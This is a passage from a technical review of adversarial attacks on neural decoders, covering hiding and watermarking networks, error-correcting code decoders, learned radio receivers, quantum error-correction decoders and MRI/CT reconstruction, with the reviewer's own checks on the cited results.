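Zhang and colleagues' tests on universal perturbations are more direct. When they removed about 7% of the pattern's components, those with the lowest frequencies, during their search, the pattern still changed 90.1% of VGG19's labels, compared with 94.4% without the filter. Forcing the pattern to be smooth made it much less effective. They conclude that a pattern must be high-frequency to fool a network on most images. They don't extend this to input-specific perturbations, which earlier research found can also work at low frequencies.

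A pattern aimed at the label "red panda" succeeded on 100% of the images in the least resistant classes but only about 40% in the most resistant ones. The label of a plain white washbasin was easy to change, while the resistant classes had repetitive textures, such as peacock feathers. Its repetitive texture may be why the photograph of a pineapple kept its label under the "sea lion" pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes twice, once by how easily a universal perturbation fools the network and once by how accurately a hiding network recovers the secret pictures. They report a cosine similarity of 0.74 between the two rankings and take it as evidence that frequency links the tasks. But two unrelated rankings of 1,000 items have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because all the ranks are positive. The result is evidence of a link only if they subtracted the average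 rank before computing the similarity.

In a further experiment that did not rely on rankings, they trained a network to produce a single perturbation that both hides a picture and fools a classifier. Within a max-norm limit of 10/255, these perturbations changed 95.8% of VGG19's labels, and the hiding decoder could still recover the secret picture with an average error of 11.1 out of 255. The same pattern can therefore control a classifier and carry a message.

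### Decoders that read one another's messages

If hiding networks all use similar frequencies, a decoder trained with one encoder might respond to messages written by another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Secrets Are Showing* with 11 networks that hide whole pictures inside others. The networks differed widely in architecture, and some worked on pixels while others worked on frequency components. In 83,050 encoded images, most of the networks made their changes mainly at medium and high frequencies.

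Liu and colleagues first used the decoder of HiNet, a well-known hiding network, on images from the ten others. The recovered pictures still contained traces of the cover, but people could often recognise the secret. To measure how recognisable the secrets were, the researchers used a separate vision network to search for the original of each recovered picture among thousands of candidates. On photographs from the COCO collection, it ranked the right one first in 64.6% of cases for the most readable hiding network and 0.6% for the least readable. It failed when given the encoded images directly, so the information must have come from the decoding.

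The other decoders could also read secrets from networks they had never trained with. Their average success rates, again counting only first-place matches, ranged from 0.6% to 35.7%. The lowest rate is above chance with so many candidates, but would have little practical use.

Liu and colleagues then examined one layer in each of the 16 blocks of HiNet's decoder, recording how much each channel's output changed when an encoded image replaced its cover. A channel is the set of outputs that a convolutional layer produces with one table of weights. Images from different hiding networks caused the largest changes in many of the same channels. In the eighth block, for example, channels 9 and 28 were among those that changed most for every hiding network.

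This could happen because the encoders make their changes in similar places. To check, the researchers subtracted each cover from its encoded image and randomised the phase of the difference's Fourier transform. The phase determines where the peaks and troughs of each wave fall, so randomising it scrambles the spatial arrangement of the changes but preserves the strength of every frequency. They then added the scrambled difference back to the cover and measured the channels again.

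Many of the same channels responded most strongly across hiding networks, even after scrambling. For each hiding network, the researchers listed the 20% of channels that responded most. They then compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of channels on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 0.11. The average score was higher than that in all 16 blocks, with or without scrambling. The decoder therefore seems to respond to the frequencies in a change, even when scrambling has destroyed the picture they formed.

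The random baseline does not rule out another explanation, that some channels react strongly to any change in the image. If so, unrelated noise would produce similar lists. A comparison with noise of the same size but different frequencies would help to separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues say the precise mechanism is still an open question.

Their results also seem to conflict with an experiment on HiDDeN. Zhu and colleagues gave a detection program five copies of HiDDeN that differed only in their random starting weights. The program was right 98% of the time when it had access to the network that made the images, but it did no better than guessing on images from a sixth copy. They concluded that each trained network produces its own pattern.

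Both findings can be true because the messages are different. A decoder that shows where the fine changes are strongest could reveal the outlines of a hidden picture without the exact code. A string of bits has no natural layout, so each pair of encoder and decoder can use an arbitrary pattern for every bit. Similar frequencies would then do little to help a decoder from another pair read the message.

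### Does depth make a decoder more sensitive?

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking*, suspect that deep networks are a poor choice for reading watermarks because they interpret Goodfellow's linear explanation to mean that each layer passes on and amplifies small errors in the input. They conjecture that deep decoders are inherently sensitive and that training protects them only against the distortions used in training.

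To test this, they trained versions of HiDDeN whose decoders had different depths. During training, they added random noise only to pixels selected by a mask. They then tested each decoder with noise on those pixels and, separately, with noise on only the remaining pixels. The two noise patterns are orthogonal because they share no pixels. Deeper decoders had lower bit error rates under the kind of noise used in training but higher rates under the other kind.

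The result shows that a deeper decoder can get better at handling one distortion and worse at handling another of the same kind. It is weaker evidence that decoders are inherently sensitive, because HiDDeN's convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position, so noise on one half of the pixels should affect them much like noise on the other half. The contrast suggests that the networks learned where the training noise would fall, or that the two masks differed in more than position. If the networks did learn where the noise would fall, the encoder may have moved the message to the pixels that were free of noise in training, which are the ones the unfamiliar noise hits.

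HiDDeN also performed badly in a separate comparison in the same paper. Li and colleagues retrained it with its usual distortions to hide 36 bits in 256 by 256 pixel images. It got 19.31% of the bits wrong even without distortion, while two newer trained systems made no errors. The depth experiment used differently trained versions, so this error rate may not apply to them, but it is a reason to be cautious about results from this retrained architecture.

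### A shallow random decoder

Li and colleagues built a decoder with only three convolutional layers and random weights. It first averages the image over small blocks, which removes much of the finest detail. After each convolution, it rescales the values in every channel to a standard spread. As in fixed-network steganography, the sender searches for a version of the image that makes the decoder output the message.

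In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this decoder recovered every 36-bit message correctly when the images were undistorted. Under moderate blurring, it made almost no errors, while two newer trained systems, whose training hadn't included blur, got about 10% and 30% of the bits wrong. Under heavy JPEG compression, its error rate stayed below 10%, but both newer systems did better because their training had included compression. It handled colour changes less well, getting 27.7% of the bits wrong after a moderate shift in hue, compared with 6.0% for a system trained against artificially generated distortions.

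The initial averaging explains some of this. It reduced the error rate from 17.7% to 4.1% under JPEG compression and from 28.5% to 4.8% under blur. Both distortions mainly damage fine detail, and the averaging prevents the message from relying on that detail. But it also raised the error rate from 0.1% to 4.6% after a change in contrast and from 0.5% to 12.5% under cropout. Larger blocks raised these two error rates further, so no setting was best for every distortion.

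Adding layers to the random decoder seems to support the claim about depth:

| Convolutional layers | Typical change to the image, as a share of the pixel range | Bit error rate, JPEG compression | Bit error rate, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 39.5% | 42.7% |

The six-layer decoder's message was more than four times as faint as the three-layer decoder's. Li and colleagues point out that a more sensitive decoder lets the search succeed with a smaller change but also amplifies distortion. However, a fainter message would be easier to damage even if both decoders responded to distortion in the same way. A fairer test would keep the hidden change the same size. The HiDDeN experiment could have the same problem, because its encoders may also have learned to produce fainter messages for deeper decoders.

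Sensitivity grows more with depth than it would in plain random ReLU networks, where theory predicts that the largest amplification barely increases with depth. That theory doesn't cover the rescaling after each layer, which can enlarge small differences, or the way the search chooses its patterns, so the experiment can't show that depth alone is responsible.

The shallow decoder resists many ordinary distortions but is still fragile to adversarial perturbations. None of the distortions in these tests was fitted to its weights. A fitted change of about 1.2% of the pixel range is enough to make the decoder output any chosen 36 bits, and the method writes its messages this way.

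## Neural decoders for error-correcting codes

Engineers have decoded noisy radio signals for decades without neural networks, and some of their algorithms come close to the best possible error rates. Error-correcting codes are therefore a good test of whether fragility comes from the task or from the network. The noise also follows a simple formula, so we can calculate how much damage a perturbation of a given size could do to any decoder.

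### Parity checks

A parity check is a rule that a particular group of bits must contain an even number of 1s. In one version of the Hamming (7,4) code, four message bits, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and three added bits, $x_5$ to $x_7$, must make these three sums even:

$$x_1+x_2+x_3+x_5,\qquad x_2+x_3+x_4+x_6,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_4+x_7.$$

The message 1011 becomes the codeword 1011000. If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 1001000, which makes the first two sums odd and leaves the third even. No other single flip has this effect, so the receiver can correct the error. Engineers call the pattern of failed checks the syndrome. It depends only on which bits flipped, not on the codeword sent.

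Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes have longer codewords, and each check covers only a few bits. LDPC(121,60), for example, uses 121 bits to carry a 60-bit message. Polar codes are another common family.

### Belief propagation

In the standard model of a noisy channel, the sender transmits +1 for each 0 and −1 for each 1, and the channel adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB, $\sigma$ is about 0.5 for the LDPC codes discussed here. The sign of a received value $y$ suggests which bit the sender transmitted, and its magnitude shows how strong the evidence is. The log-likelihood ratio combines the two:

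$$L=\ln\frac{P(0\mid y)}{P(1\mid y)}=\frac{2y}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.5, a received value of 0.1 gives a log-likelihood ratio of 0.8, or a 69% probability that the bit is 0. A received value of 0.9 gives a ratio of 7.2, or a probability above 99.9%.

Belief propagation uses the parity checks to improve these estimates. For each bit in a check, it calculates what the other bits in that check imply. Suppose the third bit of 1011000 arrives as 0.1, so its own ratio of 0.8 weakly favors 0. The other bits in the first check have ratios of −7, 6 and 8, which suggest one 1 and two 0s, so the third bit must be 1 to make the sum even. Min-sum, a simple version of the algorithm, uses the smallest magnitude among these three ratios, so the first check contributes −6. If the second check contributes −5, the total for the third bit is 0.8 − 6 − 5 = −10.2, and the decoder correctly decodes it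 as 1. The sum-product version replaces the −6 with a more exact value, about −5.6.

The algorithm repeats these calculations so that information spreads through the code. The result would be exact if the connections between bits and checks formed no loops, but practical codes have loops. *Friendly Attacks to Improve Channel Coding Reliability* (Kurmukova and Gunduz, 2024) notes that finding the most likely codeword is computationally intractable in general. Belief propagation comes close for long LDPC codes but does less well for polar codes.

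### Transformer decoders

The Error Correction Code Transformer (ECCT), which Choukroun and Wolf introduced in 2022, and the later CrossMPT replace this fixed calculation with a trained network. Both are transformers, which repeatedly update each part of the input using a weighted mixture of other parts.

ECCT and CrossMPT take as input the magnitude of each received value and the syndrome calculated from the signs. For LDPC(121,60), this gives 121 magnitudes and 61 parity checks. The network then estimates which signs the noise has flipped. ECCT puts all 182 inputs in one list and uses the code's structure to limit which of them can affect each other. CrossMPT keeps the magnitudes and checks separate and updates each from the other in turn, much as belief propagation passes information between bits and checks.

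This input has a discontinuity that the input to belief propagation does not. If a received value changes from 0.001 to −0.001, its log-likelihood ratio hardly changes, but every check containing that bit switches between passed and failed. A well-trained network should give the switch little weight because the magnitude is close to zero, but the architecture does not guarantee this. An attacker could exploit this by concentrating a perturbation on the values closest to zero.

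### Perturbations made for ECCT and CrossMPT

Lei and colleagues report the inverse frame error rate, which is the average number of codewords per decoding error. For CrossMPT on LDPC(49,24) at 6 dB, this was 50,000 without perturbations. It fell to 9,800 with random perturbations, 640 with a universal perturbation, 170 with input-specific perturbations from a single gradient step, and 26 with input-specific perturbations from a multi-step gradient search.

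The first figure is imprecise because an error rate of 1 in 50,000 produces only about 20 errors in a million test codewords. By chance, a decoder with that error rate could easily measure anywhere from about 30,000 to 80,000, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the falls to 640 and 26.

To compare decoders, Lei and colleagues made perturbations for ECCT on LDPC(121,60) and applied them to the other decoders. They limited the perturbation's norm to 0.001 of the received signal's norm. The table gives the average number of codewords per error at 6 dB. DDECC is a neural decoder that removes noise in several steps.

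| Decoder | No perturbation | Random | Universal, made for ECCT | Input-specific, made for ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| DDECC | 14,000 | 3,200 | 950 | 73 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

CrossMPT was slightly better than sum-product on unperturbed signals but far worse on perturbed ones. Perturbations made for CrossMPT reduced its figure to 30, and those made for ECCT were nearly as harmful to it, so the neural decoders seem to share many weaknesses.

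The differences were smaller in stronger noise. At 4 dB, the input-specific perturbations reduced CrossMPT's figure from 21 to 9.2 and sum-product's from 16 to 13. Errors are already frequent at that noise level, so a perturbation can't worsen performance as much.

### Universal directions from gradients

Following the average gradient of the loss over many received signals can produce a weak universal perturbation, because opposite gradients cancel. If the gradients for two signals are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), which leaves the first input value unchanged even though the loss is most sensitive to it for both signals.

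Lei and colleagues also use a method that avoids this cancellation. Let $q_i$ be the gradient for signal $i$, $\delta$ a direction of length 1, and $a$ the distance moved along it, which can be positive or negative. If $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, the loss rises by at least $a\,\delta\cdot q_i-\beta a^2/2$. The best choice of $a$ for each signal makes this guaranteed rise

$$\max_a\left(a\,\delta\cdot q_i-\frac{\beta}{2}a^2\right)=\frac{(\delta\cdot q_i)^2}{2\beta}.$$

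Averaging over $N$ signals gives

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;\delta^\top\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N q_iq_i^\top\right)\delta.$$

The top principal component of the gradients maximises this expression. It is the direction along which their average squared size is largest. In the example, this is the direction of the first input value, where the average square is 9, compared with 1 for the second.

The derivation chooses the sign of $a$ separately for each signal, but a universal perturbation must use the same sign for all of them. Changing the first input value in a fixed direction would raise the loss for one signal in the example and lower it for the other. This can still do a lot of harm when errors are rare, because raising the loss on a signal may cause an error, while lowering it doesn't help if the decoder already gets the signal right.

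For CrossMPT on LDPC(49,24), the principal component caused an average of one error per 340 codewords, more than the universal perturbation from the step-by-step search did. Lei and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating the direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ if the top component clearly stands out from the second. Like universal perturbations of images, the method depends on different inputs sharing sensitive directions.

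### Are these losses possible at the stated size?

Random perturbations cause surprisingly large losses. Lei and colleagues did not report the following calculations, which are an independent check based on the channel formula and the published error rates.

A random perturbation whose norm is 0.001 times the signal's acts almost exactly like slightly more channel noise. At 6 dB, it raises the noise variance by about 0.0005%. Judging by CrossMPT's error rates at 5 and 6 dB, the fall from 17,000 to 3,800 would require roughly 10% more noise. The fivefold loss on LDPC(49,24) would require a similar increase.

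A perturbation larger than stated can't fully explain this either. With 10% more noise, sum-product would have fallen from 15,000 to about 3,000, but it fell only to 14,000. The tests of the neural decoders may have differed from the clean tests in some other way, or the perturbation size may have varied between decoders.

We can check the universal perturbations without knowing anything about the decoder. If $p$ is its frame error rate and $\Phi(t)$ the share of a normal distribution below $t$ standard deviations, a fixed perturbation can raise the error rate to at most

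$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The worst case is a decoder whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. For LDPC(121,60), the stated limit allows a perturbation about 0.024$\sigma$ long, which could at most reduce ECCT's figure from 11,000 to about 10,000. Even in the worst case, reducing it to 800 would require a perturbation about 3% as long as the signal, which is 30 times the stated limit.

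Input-specific perturbations have no such upper limit, because they can push each signal towards a different error. If a decoder treats all codewords alike, as sum-product does, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the best input-specific perturbations raise its error rate by at least the amount the same formula gives. At the stated size, the unavoidable loss for sum-product is only about 10%. At 3% of the signal's norm, sum-product's figure would fall from 15,000 to 1,000 or less. How much of the damage is inherent in the task therefore depends on the perturbations' true size.

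The ranking of the perturbations is more reliable than the size of their effects. For all three neural decoders, random perturbations did the least harm and input-specific ones the most. An error in the stated norm that affected all the perturbations equally wouldn't produce that ranking. The fall to 17 could also have occurred at the stated norm, but only if errors lie extremely close to many ordinary signals.

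### Belief propagation under its own gradients

The comparison favours belief propagation because Lei and colleagues designed the perturbations to target ECCT. A decoder that is vulnerable in different directions could resist these perturbations and still fail under ones designed to target it.

Kurmukova and Gunduz show that such a test is feasible. They compute gradients through belief propagation itself, but use them to help the decoder. They run many noisy copies of a codeword through the decoder, average the gradients, and adjust the transmitted signal to reduce the loss while keeping its total power fixed. They keep a change only if the error rate falls.

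Kurmukova and Gunduz report that these changes improved belief propagation on both LDPC and polar codes. In their tests, the changes lowered the bit error rate more than adding trainable weights to the algorithm did. A gradient search can therefore find directions in which belief propagation is sensitive, and an attacker could try the opposite changes. How much harm those would do at a given size remains to be measured.

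With their method, a change that helps the all-zero codeword helps another codeword only if its sign is reversed wherever that codeword has a 1. ECCT and CrossMPT have the same symmetry, so a universal perturbation that harms one codeword could help another. A fair test of such a perturbation therefore has to include many codewords.

### Learned transmitters and receivers

Some systems train the transmitter as well as the receiver, so the networks also learn the code. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, tested a pair of networks that sends 4 bits as 14 numbers. They built a universal perturbation from ten random messages, using much the same procedure as for images. It raised the block error rate, the share of messages decoded wrongly, far more than random jamming of equal power.

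They then attacked a second receiver without using its weights. They made many perturbations for the first system, shifted them randomly in time, and kept the ones that still worked. They again took the first principal component, which harmed the second system more than jamming did, even when the attacker's signal wasn't synchronised with the transmitter.

For comparison, Sadeghi and Larsson used the Hamming (7,4) code with a decoder that always finds the most likely codeword. Without interference, it performed about as well as the learned system, but it made fewer errors under attack. The perturbation harmed it no more than jamming did. However, they designed the perturbation for a neural receiver, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with ECCT.

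The perturbation was also large, with a quarter of the signal's power and therefore half its norm. For a Hamming codeword sent as seven values of +1 or −1, half the norm is about 1.32. The best possible decoder tolerates a change of up to 1.73 towards the nearest other codeword, so an attacker who knew the codeword could use up three quarters of this margin before the channel added any noise. With only 14 input values, adversarial perturbations also have much less advantage over random ones than with photographs.

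Later work is mainly about stronger attacks. In *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a network turns random numbers into perturbations without access to the transmitted signal. A second network is trained to distinguish perturbed signals from ordinary ones, and the first is trained to make its perturbations harder to detect. Chen and colleagues report higher error rates than with earlier attacks, including on a simulated channel to a high-speed train. The attacker still needs some decoder, because the generator's training uses a decoder's output, although they describe the attack as requiring no information about the target.

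*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to find perturbations instead of relying only on gradients. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters candidate perturbations and keeps the most harmful. When the receiver is unknown, the attack searches against several substitute decoders at once and combines the results into one direction. This approach depends on different learned receivers sharing weaknesses, as ECCT and CrossMPT seem to.

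### Decoders for quantum codes

Reading a quantum computer's qubits directly disturbs the information they hold. Quantum error correction therefore spreads one logical qubit's information over many physical qubits and repeatedly measures parity checks on them. The decoder uses the results of these checks, called the syndrome, to estimate whether errors have changed the logical qubit. The standard classical method, minimum-weight perfect matching, looks for the simplest or most likely set of errors that explains the failed checks.

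Neural decoders can outperform matching on real devices. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) compares AlphaQubit, a transformer trained on experimental data, with an improved form of matching on Google's hardware. The error suppression factor, which measures how much the logical error rate falls as the code gets larger, was 2.18 for AlphaQubit and 2.04 for matching. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) finds that a neural decoder's lead over ordinary matching was larger on hardware than in simulations, and attributes this to correlated errors that matching handles poorly.

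AlphaQubit 2 also works well when noise strength varies by a factor of at least 16, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025). But a decoder's tolerance of random noise is little evidence that it can resist adversarial perturbations.

Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to attack a neural decoder by flipping syndrome bits. The attacker changed the decoder's answer from "no logical error" to "logical error" in 91.2% of cases, with an average of 1.02 flips. Most successful attacks flipped the same bit. Against an adversarially trained decoder, the original attacker succeeded in only 16.2% of cases, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak bit.

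The syndrome in this experiment had only eight bits, so a single flip changed an eighth of the input. The flip also turned one possible syndrome into another, for which "logical error" might be the better answer. Ikeda kept the original label as the correct one, so the success rate doesn't distinguish the decoder's mistakes from sensible changes of answer. Adversarial training on these labels reduced accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. Always answering "no logical error" would have been right about 92% of the time.

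Lenssen and Paler (2025), in *Fooling the Decoder*, searched for harmful combinations of physical errors instead of changing the syndrome directly. They attacked DeepQ, a small neural decoder trained by reinforcement learning. In each round, they drew 32 sets of errors from the ordinary noise model and applied the one for which DeepQ predicted the worst outcome. The logical qubit survived an average of 60 measurement cycles, compared with about 100,000 under ordinary noise.

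The whole sequence of errors was implausible, even though each set was plausible by itself. The search selected the worst of 32 candidates about 12 times in a row, and Lenssen and Paler estimate the probability of this happening by chance at about $32^{-12}$, or $10^{-18}$. An attacker would also need to control which physical errors occur, and Lenssen and Paler know of no component in present machines that would allow this.

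We can't tell whether the weakness is specific to the neural decoder without seeing how matching handles the same sequences. But a separate check shows that DeepQ falls short of the best possible decoder. The code it used can correct any two simultaneous errors, yet DeepQ failed on 0.5% of the 1,200 possible two-error patterns, so a better decoder could avoid at least these failures.

Besides the syndrome, many practical decoders, including classical ones, use estimates of how often each kind of error occurs. *Decoder-Prior Poisoning in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) shows that corrupting these estimates can substantially raise the logical error rate even if the syndrome stays the same.

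## Reconstructing medical images from few measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't record an image directly. It measures the strengths of waves of different spatial frequencies in the image, and a decoder turns these measurements into a picture. Measuring fewer frequencies shortens the scan but leaves the decoder with fewer measurements than pixels. In symbols,

$$y = Ax + e,$$

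where $x$ is the image with $N$ pixels, $y$ the list of $m$ measurements, $e$ the noise, and $A$ a table of numbers that describes the scanner. For MRI, $A$ takes the Fourier transform and keeps only the measured frequencies. In computed tomography (CT), it calculates how much X-ray radiation the body absorbs along lines from a limited number of directions.

If a pattern contains only unmeasured frequencies, adding it to the image leaves $y$ unchanged. The set of all such patterns is called the kernel of $A$. In one set of knee scans discussed below, the image has 102,400 pixels and the scanner takes 17,178 measurements, so the kernel has at least 85,222 dimensions. As *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains, so few measurements generally can't determine the image uniquely, even without noise. Every method therefore needs assumptions about what images look like. Classical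 methods assume, for example, that images have few edges, while a neural network learns its assumptions from training images.

Other patterns change the measurements only very slightly. If a detail has a Euclidean norm of 1 and 0.01% of its squared norm lies at measured frequencies, it changes the measurements by 0.01. A decoder must amplify that difference 100 times to recover the detail fully.

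### Tests on six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested four MRI networks and two CT networks. The MRI networks used between 15% and 60% of the full set of measurements, and the CT networks used 50 viewing directions. To find a harmful perturbation $r$ of the image, they maximised

$$\tfrac12\,\|f(A(x+r))-f(Ax)\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|r\|_2^2,$$

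where $f$ is the network and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large perturbations. The search starts from a random pattern and repeatedly follows the gradient. The correct output for the perturbed measurements is $x+r$, which looks almost the same as $x$ when $r$ is small.

The searches found harmful perturbations for three of the MRI networks and one of the CT networks. For the Deep MRI network, an invisible perturbation produced artefacts that a doctor might mistake for anatomy, and a larger but still barely visible one made the heart scan almost unrecognisable. For AUTOMAP, both the perturbation and the damage resembled random noise. A small heart symbol that the researchers had added to a brain scan gradually disappeared. Noisy MRI images are common, so a doctor might not suspect that anything was missing.

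Antun and colleagues ranked the perturbations by size and showed what they looked like, but didn't report their norms. Their search also penalizes large perturbations without setting a fixed size limit, so we can't calculate amplification factors from the published results.

Antun and colleagues also tested whether the networks preserve small, clearly visible details, using letters and the symbols from playing cards. A CT network called Ell 50, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them. DAGAN, an MRI network, blurred them badly. Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training images contained no such symbols. They noticed that networks that were very stable against tiny perturbations tended to lose details, and those that kept details tended to be unstable.

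When the researchers gave five networks more measurements than they had received in training, image quality improved only for Deep MRI. It fell for DAGAN and both CT networks, and stopped improving for another network. The sixth network, AUTOMAP, can't accept a different number of measurements.

For comparison, Antun and colleagues used classical methods that look for an image that matches the measurements and has a sparse description, meaning one with few significant components. The perturbations had little visible effect on these methods, so a good reconstruction was still possible from the perturbed measurements. However, they had designed the perturbations for the networks, so the comparison has the same weakness as the tests of belief propagation on radio signals.

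### How accuracy can force instability

In *The troublesome kernel* (2020), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues relate instability to the kernel of $A$. Suppose a decoder $f$ recovers two images, $x$ and $x'$, each to within an error of $r$, where $r$ is now a number and not a perturbation. The distance between the images can't exceed the length of a route from $x$ to the decoder's output for $x$, then to its output for $x'$, and finally to $x'$:

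$$\|x-x'\| \;\le\; r+\|f(Ax)-f(Ax')\|+r.$$

Subtracting $2r$ and dividing by the distance between the measurements gives

$$\frac{\|f(Ax)-f(Ax')\|}{\|Ax-Ax'\|} \;\ge\; \frac{\|x-x'\|-2r}{\|A(x-x')\|}.$$

The left side is the amplification factor. For images that are 1 apart, with measurements 0.01 apart and $r$ = 0.1, the factor is at least (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80.

The bound also explains how an invisible change to an image can make a false detail appear. Let $x$ be a healthy scan and $x'$ the same scan with a tumour, and suppose their difference has a norm of 1 but its measurements have a norm of only 0.01. If we add only the tumour's measured frequencies to the healthy scan, the change has a norm of 0.01 and is probably invisible, but the altered scan now has the same measurements as $x'$. A decoder that correctly shows the tumour in $x'$ must therefore also show it when reconstructing the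 altered healthy scan.

This derivation applies to any decoder, whether or not it is neural or nonlinear. A linear decoder that recovers the detail by multiplying its trace by 100 is just as unstable. The instability comes from trying to recover more than the measurements reliably contain. A decoder can avoid it only by giving up accuracy on at least one of the two images. If its amplification factor is at most 10, its two outputs differ by at most 0.1, so its error on one of the images must be at least 0.45. For example, it might show a faint blur in both cases.

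Many networks, including Deep MRI, have steps that make the reconstruction agree with the measurements. Some ambiguity remains, because two different images can agree with almost the same measurements. These steps constrain only the measured frequencies, and the unmeasured ones still depend on what the network has learned.

The bound applies only if the decoder recovers both images. A decoder can be both accurate and stable if no two visibly different plausible images have nearly identical measurements. Compressed sensing, the theory behind many classical methods, proves that this is possible for sufficiently sparse images and suitable measurements. The error then stays below a constant times the size of the noise.

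The bound also doesn't show that all the failures found by Antun and colleagues were unavoidable. The classical methods coped with those perturbations, and the networks didn't always give better images on clean measurements, so some of the instability may have brought no gain in accuracy. The subtitle of *The Troublesome Kernel* changed in a similar direction. In the first version it was "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable", while in the journal version it refers to an accuracy-stability tradeoff in inverse problems and doesn't mention deep learning.

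### Attacking the classical method too

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, objected that Antun and colleagues had searched for harmful perturbations only against networks. They trained more than 25 networks and attacked a classical method, total-variation minimisation, in the same way. This method chooses the image that solves

$$\min_x\;\|\nabla x\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|Ax-y\|_2\le\eta,$$

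where $\nabla x$ lists the differences between neighbouring pixels and $\eta$ is the noise level. It therefore prefers images with large uniform areas and few edges. Computing its gradient is difficult because its output is itself the result of an optimisation. Genzel and colleagues treated each step of the optimisation as a layer and calculated the gradient through all of them.

For every method, the researchers searched for the measurement perturbation, up to a fixed Euclidean norm, that caused the largest reconstruction error. They used projected gradient descent from several random starting points. The tasks included reconstructing synthetic images of ellipses and real knee scans from the public fastMRI dataset.

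The table shows the error as a percentage of the image's norm, averaged over 50 ellipse images and 30 knee images. Perturbation sizes are percentages of the measurements' norm. UNet makes a crude reconstruction, then cleans it up with a network. ItNet alternates this cleanup with steps that make the image fit the measurements better.

| Method | Ellipses, no noise | Ellipses, 8% random | Ellipses, 8% adversarial | Knees, no added noise | Knees, 2.5% adversarial |
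|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.44 | 5.52 | 20.72 | 8.39 | 12.96 |
| UNet | 2.94 | 3.72 | 20.41 | 8.18 | 9.84 |
| ItNet | 1.45 | 2.50 | 18.98 | 7.08 | 9.20 |

Adversarial perturbations did far more harm than random ones to all three methods, so that gap isn't unique to neural networks. Without noise, total variation was best on ellipses, which fit its assumptions perfectly. It remained slightly better under adversarial perturbations of 0.5%, but ItNet overtook it at 1%. On knee scans, both networks were more accurate than total variation at every perturbation size tested.

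At the highest noise level, the perturbations made for ItNet on images of ellipses introduced false ellipses. Genzel and colleagues gave the same measurements to total variation, which produced the same false ellipses. The perturbation had in effect added the traces of ellipses to the measurements, so a reasonable decoder would show them. Perturbations made for total variation did not similarly affect the networks.

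Robustness also depended on which frequencies were measured. In the knee experiment above, the scanner measured about 17% of the frequencies, along lines through the centre. The original fastMRI task uses parallel lines and measures about 23%. Despite the additional measurements, both total variation and a network were less robust on this task, and small perturbations caused line-shaped artefacts in both. Genzel and colleagues attribute this to vertical features lying closer to the kernel, which is consistent with the theory of Gottschling and colleagues.

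### Adding noise during training

Genzel and colleagues trained their networks with random noise, drawing a new sample each time a training image came up. Without this noise, ItNet's error on handwritten digits rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise. In a CT experiment with a 1% perturbation, a UNet trained without noise turned almost invisible distortions into clear artefacts, while one trained with noise was much more stable.

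A simple case shows why this can help. Suppose a detail varies with a standard deviation of 1 and leaves a trace 0.01 times as large in a single measurement. If that measurement has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the linear decoder with the smallest average squared error multiplies it by

$$g=\frac{0.01}{0.01^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Without noise, $g$ is 100 and the decoder recovers all of the detail. With $\sigma$ = 0.01, $g$ is 50 and the decoder recovers half of the detail's strength. With $\sigma$ = 0.1, $g$ falls to about 1 and the decoder recovers only about 1% of it. Training with noise therefore reduces instability by reducing the decoder's reliance on faint traces, but it doesn't restore the information missing from the measurements.

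Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with noise of this kind did little to protect digit classifiers against adversarial perturbations. The loss function may explain why it helps reconstruction networks more. A classifier's loss hardly changes when noise shifts its scores slightly without bringing it close to a different answer, but a reconstruction network is penalised for any amplified noise that appears in the image.

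Real training data can hide the problem. Researchers often use a complete scan as the correct image and delete some of its measurements to make the input. The scan contains noise, but the image and the remaining measurements share that noise, so they match perfectly. The network is therefore never trained on a mismatch between them unless the researchers add more noise.

Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier tests had been trained without noise. The lack of noise can't explain every failure, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP was trained with added white noise. The amount or kind of noise may have been unsuitable, or AUTOMAP's architecture may have caused its failure. AUTOMAP maps measurements to images through large fully connected layers and, unlike the other five networks, doesn't start from a standard reconstruction.

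### What average errors can miss

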